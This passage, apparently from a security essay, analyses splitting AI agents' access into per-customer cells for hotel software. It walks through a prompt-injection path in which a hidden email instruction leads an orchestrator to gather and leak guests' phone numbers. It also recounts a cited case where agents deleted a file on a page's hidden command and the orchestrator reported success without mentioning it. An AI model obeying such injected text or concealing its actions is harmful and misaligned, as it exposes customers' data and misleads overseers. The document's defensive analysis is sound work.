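An orchestrator can carry an attack between cells even when their credentials are completely separate. Suppose a guest sends the Lyon hotel an email containing a hidden instruction to collect guests' phone numbers from every hotel. Lyon's instance quotes the email in its reply, perhaps as an example of a complaint. The orchestrator reads the reply in the same context as the owner's question and follows the instruction. It asks the instances in Nice and Lille for their guests' phone numbers, which they retrieve with their own valid credentials.

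The phone numbers then go back to the orchestrator. If it can send email, it can pass them to the attacker. If it can't, it may include them in its next message to Lyon, where the compromised instance may have a way to send them out. The attacker can therefore get data from all three cells even though each credential works only in its own.

If agents check who is calling them, as AWS recommends, Lyon's instance can't give Nice's instance orders directly. The check doesn't block an attacker's request sent through the return path, because the orchestrator that passes it on is the approved coordinator.

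*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested attacks on a system of six agents. Instructions hidden in messages between agents worked 31% of the time, and attacks that manipulated the orchestrator worked 28% of the time. Successful attacks on the orchestrator did the most damage, because one compromised agent caused the whole system to fail. The rates could be quite different in another company's system, but attacking the orchestrator doesn't depend on anything unusual about the system tested.

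Adding a second agent to check the first may not help. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked for a summary of a page that contained a hidden instruction to delete a file. One agent read the page, deleted the file and returned the summary. A second agent read the same page to check the summary, confirmed it and carried out the deletion too. The orchestrator, which was in the best position to notice, accepted both replies and reported success without mentioning the deletion.

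A company can narrow the return path by limiting what the orchestrator can get from the instances. If the instances have read-only credentials for prices, bookings and emails but not for guests' contact details, they can't supply phone numbers from the guest records, even if the orchestrator asks for them. The company can also have the orchestrator choose all its questions before it reads any replies, and give the replies to a separate instance that writes the report and has no tools. An injected instruction can then distort the report but can't trigger new requests. The drawback is that the orchestrator can't follow up on replies, so it can't ask the Nice instance about building work after the Lyon instance mentions it.

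Masking personal data before it leaves each cell reduces what an attacker can collect. In the hotel system, all tool results pass through one function that hides contact details. Baig and colleagues checked 500 random records and found that the function had hidden every telephone number and reduced every date of birth to a year. It leaves guests' names visible because staff need them. It identifies personal data by database column name, so it could miss a phone number a guest had typed into a comment.

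#### A store of aggregated data

Each cell can send a few totals to a shared store every night, such as the number of rooms sold and the average price. The agent that answers the owner's question reads the store and has no access to the cells. The cells should send the data themselves, because a store that fetched it would need credentials for all 20 cells. Begg and Kang's design includes a shared data store and central analytics alongside the cells.

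The store would show the owner that Lyon's average price fell in July while the others' rose, but not that there was a building site. The store is best for questions that come up often, since each new kind of figure requires changing the export in every cell.

Totals and averages can still reveal one customer's data to another. If the store gives an average price for hotels in Lille and only one hotel there uses the software, the average is that hotel's price. Requiring at least five hotels per figure prevents this. But an agent that can get totals for six hotels and for five of them can subtract to find the sixth hotel's figure, so the store also has to restrict overlapping groups.

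The figures in the store can help identify practices at one customer that could help another. For example, they might show fewer night calls at hotels that send late arrivals a door code. A person can then write the advice in general terms and add it to every hotel's instructions, so that no text from Nice's records enters Lyon's cell.

### The case against strict division

Critics of strict division can argue that it makes agents less useful every day to prevent incidents that may never happen. Companies buy agents partly to connect facts that people keep in separate places, and a cell boundary blocks that. An owner who gets three disconnected reports may decide that the agent is not worth paying for.

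The 22.9-point loss that Park and colleagues measured would apply only to tasks that need facts from several cells. If these are 5% of all tasks, the overall success rate would fall by about 1.1 points. That average is misleading if the 5% include the questions that matter most to the company's largest customers. For those questions, a temporary read-only credential for the owner's hotels is a reasonable exception, since an error or attack would expose only that owner's data.

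#### Duplicated work

Separate instances also repeat each other's work. Suppose a bug in the booking software affects all 20 cells, and an agent needs an hour to find the cause and five minutes to repair each cell. One agent with access to every cell finishes in 160 minutes. Twenty instances that don't share findings take 1,300 minutes in total, and some may choose different repairs, which makes the cells harder to maintain.

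Most of this waste comes from keeping the diagnosis inside a cell. If the first instance to find the cause reports it to an engineer, who writes and tests a patch for all the cells, the total work is little more than it would be with one agent. But this works only if someone notices that the 20 faults are the same. If each instance entered the software version and error code in a form, an ordinary program could group the faults.

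#### Slower response to attacks

Attackers don't confine themselves to one cell, so investigators who need separate approval for each cell may fall behind. If a colleague takes ten minutes to approve access to each cell, the approvals for 20 cells take more than three hours. Some attacks are also hard to see from inside one cell. An investigator who can see only one hotel's logs would probably take a single failed login for a mistyped password, but would suspect an attack if the logs of 20 hotels each showed a failed login from the same address.

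Fixed-format log entries solve much of the detection problem. Each cell can send the time, account, internet address and result of each login to a central program, without the text of emails or prompts. For investigations, the company can prepare a short-lived role that reads the logs of every cell. Since logs can contain planted instructions, agents using this role should not be able to change anything or send messages outside. Staff can then make changes cell by cell. This is still slower than giving one agent full access, and during a fast attack the delay could allow more damage than the separation prevents.

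#### Permanent exceptions

Staff may work around a boundary they find too inconvenient. Besides lending agents their own roles, developers tend to add permissions as an agent gains tools but not to remove permissions it no longer needs, according to AWS. An agent that began with read-only access can end up able to delete data in several services. Strict cells may leave a company worse off than looser rules that everyone follows if one permanent role opens all the cells, because managers believe the cells protect them.

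The best approach is to make temporary access quicker to get than permanent access. When a task clearly needs one more cell, the company can issue a credential for it within seconds and have it expire automatically. *SkillScope* (2026) gives some evidence that this can work for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code for particular jobs. Removing unnecessary privileges outright seriously harmed legitimate tasks. When the software kept those privileges out of the normal procedure but allowed them if the task required them, all 249 tasks still succeeded, and unnecessary privileged actions fell from 472 to 54.

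The manager should decide whether to widen access, as with the choice of hotel, because an agent that has read a hostile email may ask for access to Nice and give a convincing reason.

### Measurements of narrowed access

There seems to be no published test that runs the same agents on the same tasks with and without a cell boundary. Several studies measure other kinds of restriction, and their results vary widely.

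*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested a program that read each task's description and predicted which of 15 permissions the task needed, such as reading a database or sending external email. The program withheld at least one necessary permission in 21 of 100 test tasks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 11. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system must withhold necessary permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and grant few unnecessary ones, and neither classifier met both requirements at any setting. Restricting agents to the predicted permissions removed 84% of the permissions they would otherwise have held, weighted by how dangerous each was, compared with 28% for limits based only on the department.

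The tasks came from an invented company, and no agent tried to do them. The figures measure how often an agent would lack something it needed, but the agent might still have found another way or asked for permission. Limits by customer should cause fewer of these errors, because the login usually identifies the hotel, while software has to guess which tools a task will need.

In *GapLeak* (2026), agents carried out tasks on websites that tried to draw out users' personal information. Instructions restricting what the agents could access raised their privacy score from 10.3% to 23.3% but lowered their task completion rate from 52.8% to 29.8%. The paper elsewhere gives the completion rate without the restriction as 41.1%, so the drop was between 11 and 23 points. The restrictions were instructions to the model, not limits on its credentials, and they seem to have failed on both privacy, which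 remained poor, and task completion.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) found almost no loss in performance when it tested an access-control layer on 214 tasks involving 52 tools. Restricted agents did about as well as unrestricted ones, or better, on tasks that needed one tool or at least three. The difference from Noyan's result may come from what each system restricted. A rule that blocks only actions the task doesn't need won't affect the outcome, but a rule that misjudges the task makes it fail.

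A company can measure how much dividing access lowers the success rate by running the same wide tasks on a test copy of its systems, once with one credential for all cells and once with separate instances. If the rate fell from 80% to 57%, about the size of the loss in Park and colleagues' tests, some 63 tasks in each arrangement would give an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual significance level. A company with 10,000 tasks a day, 5% of them wide, would collect enough examples in a few hours. It can also log every request that a cell refuses and have staff sort the refusals into blocked mistakes and legitimate work, which would show where the cell boundaries don't match how customers use the service.
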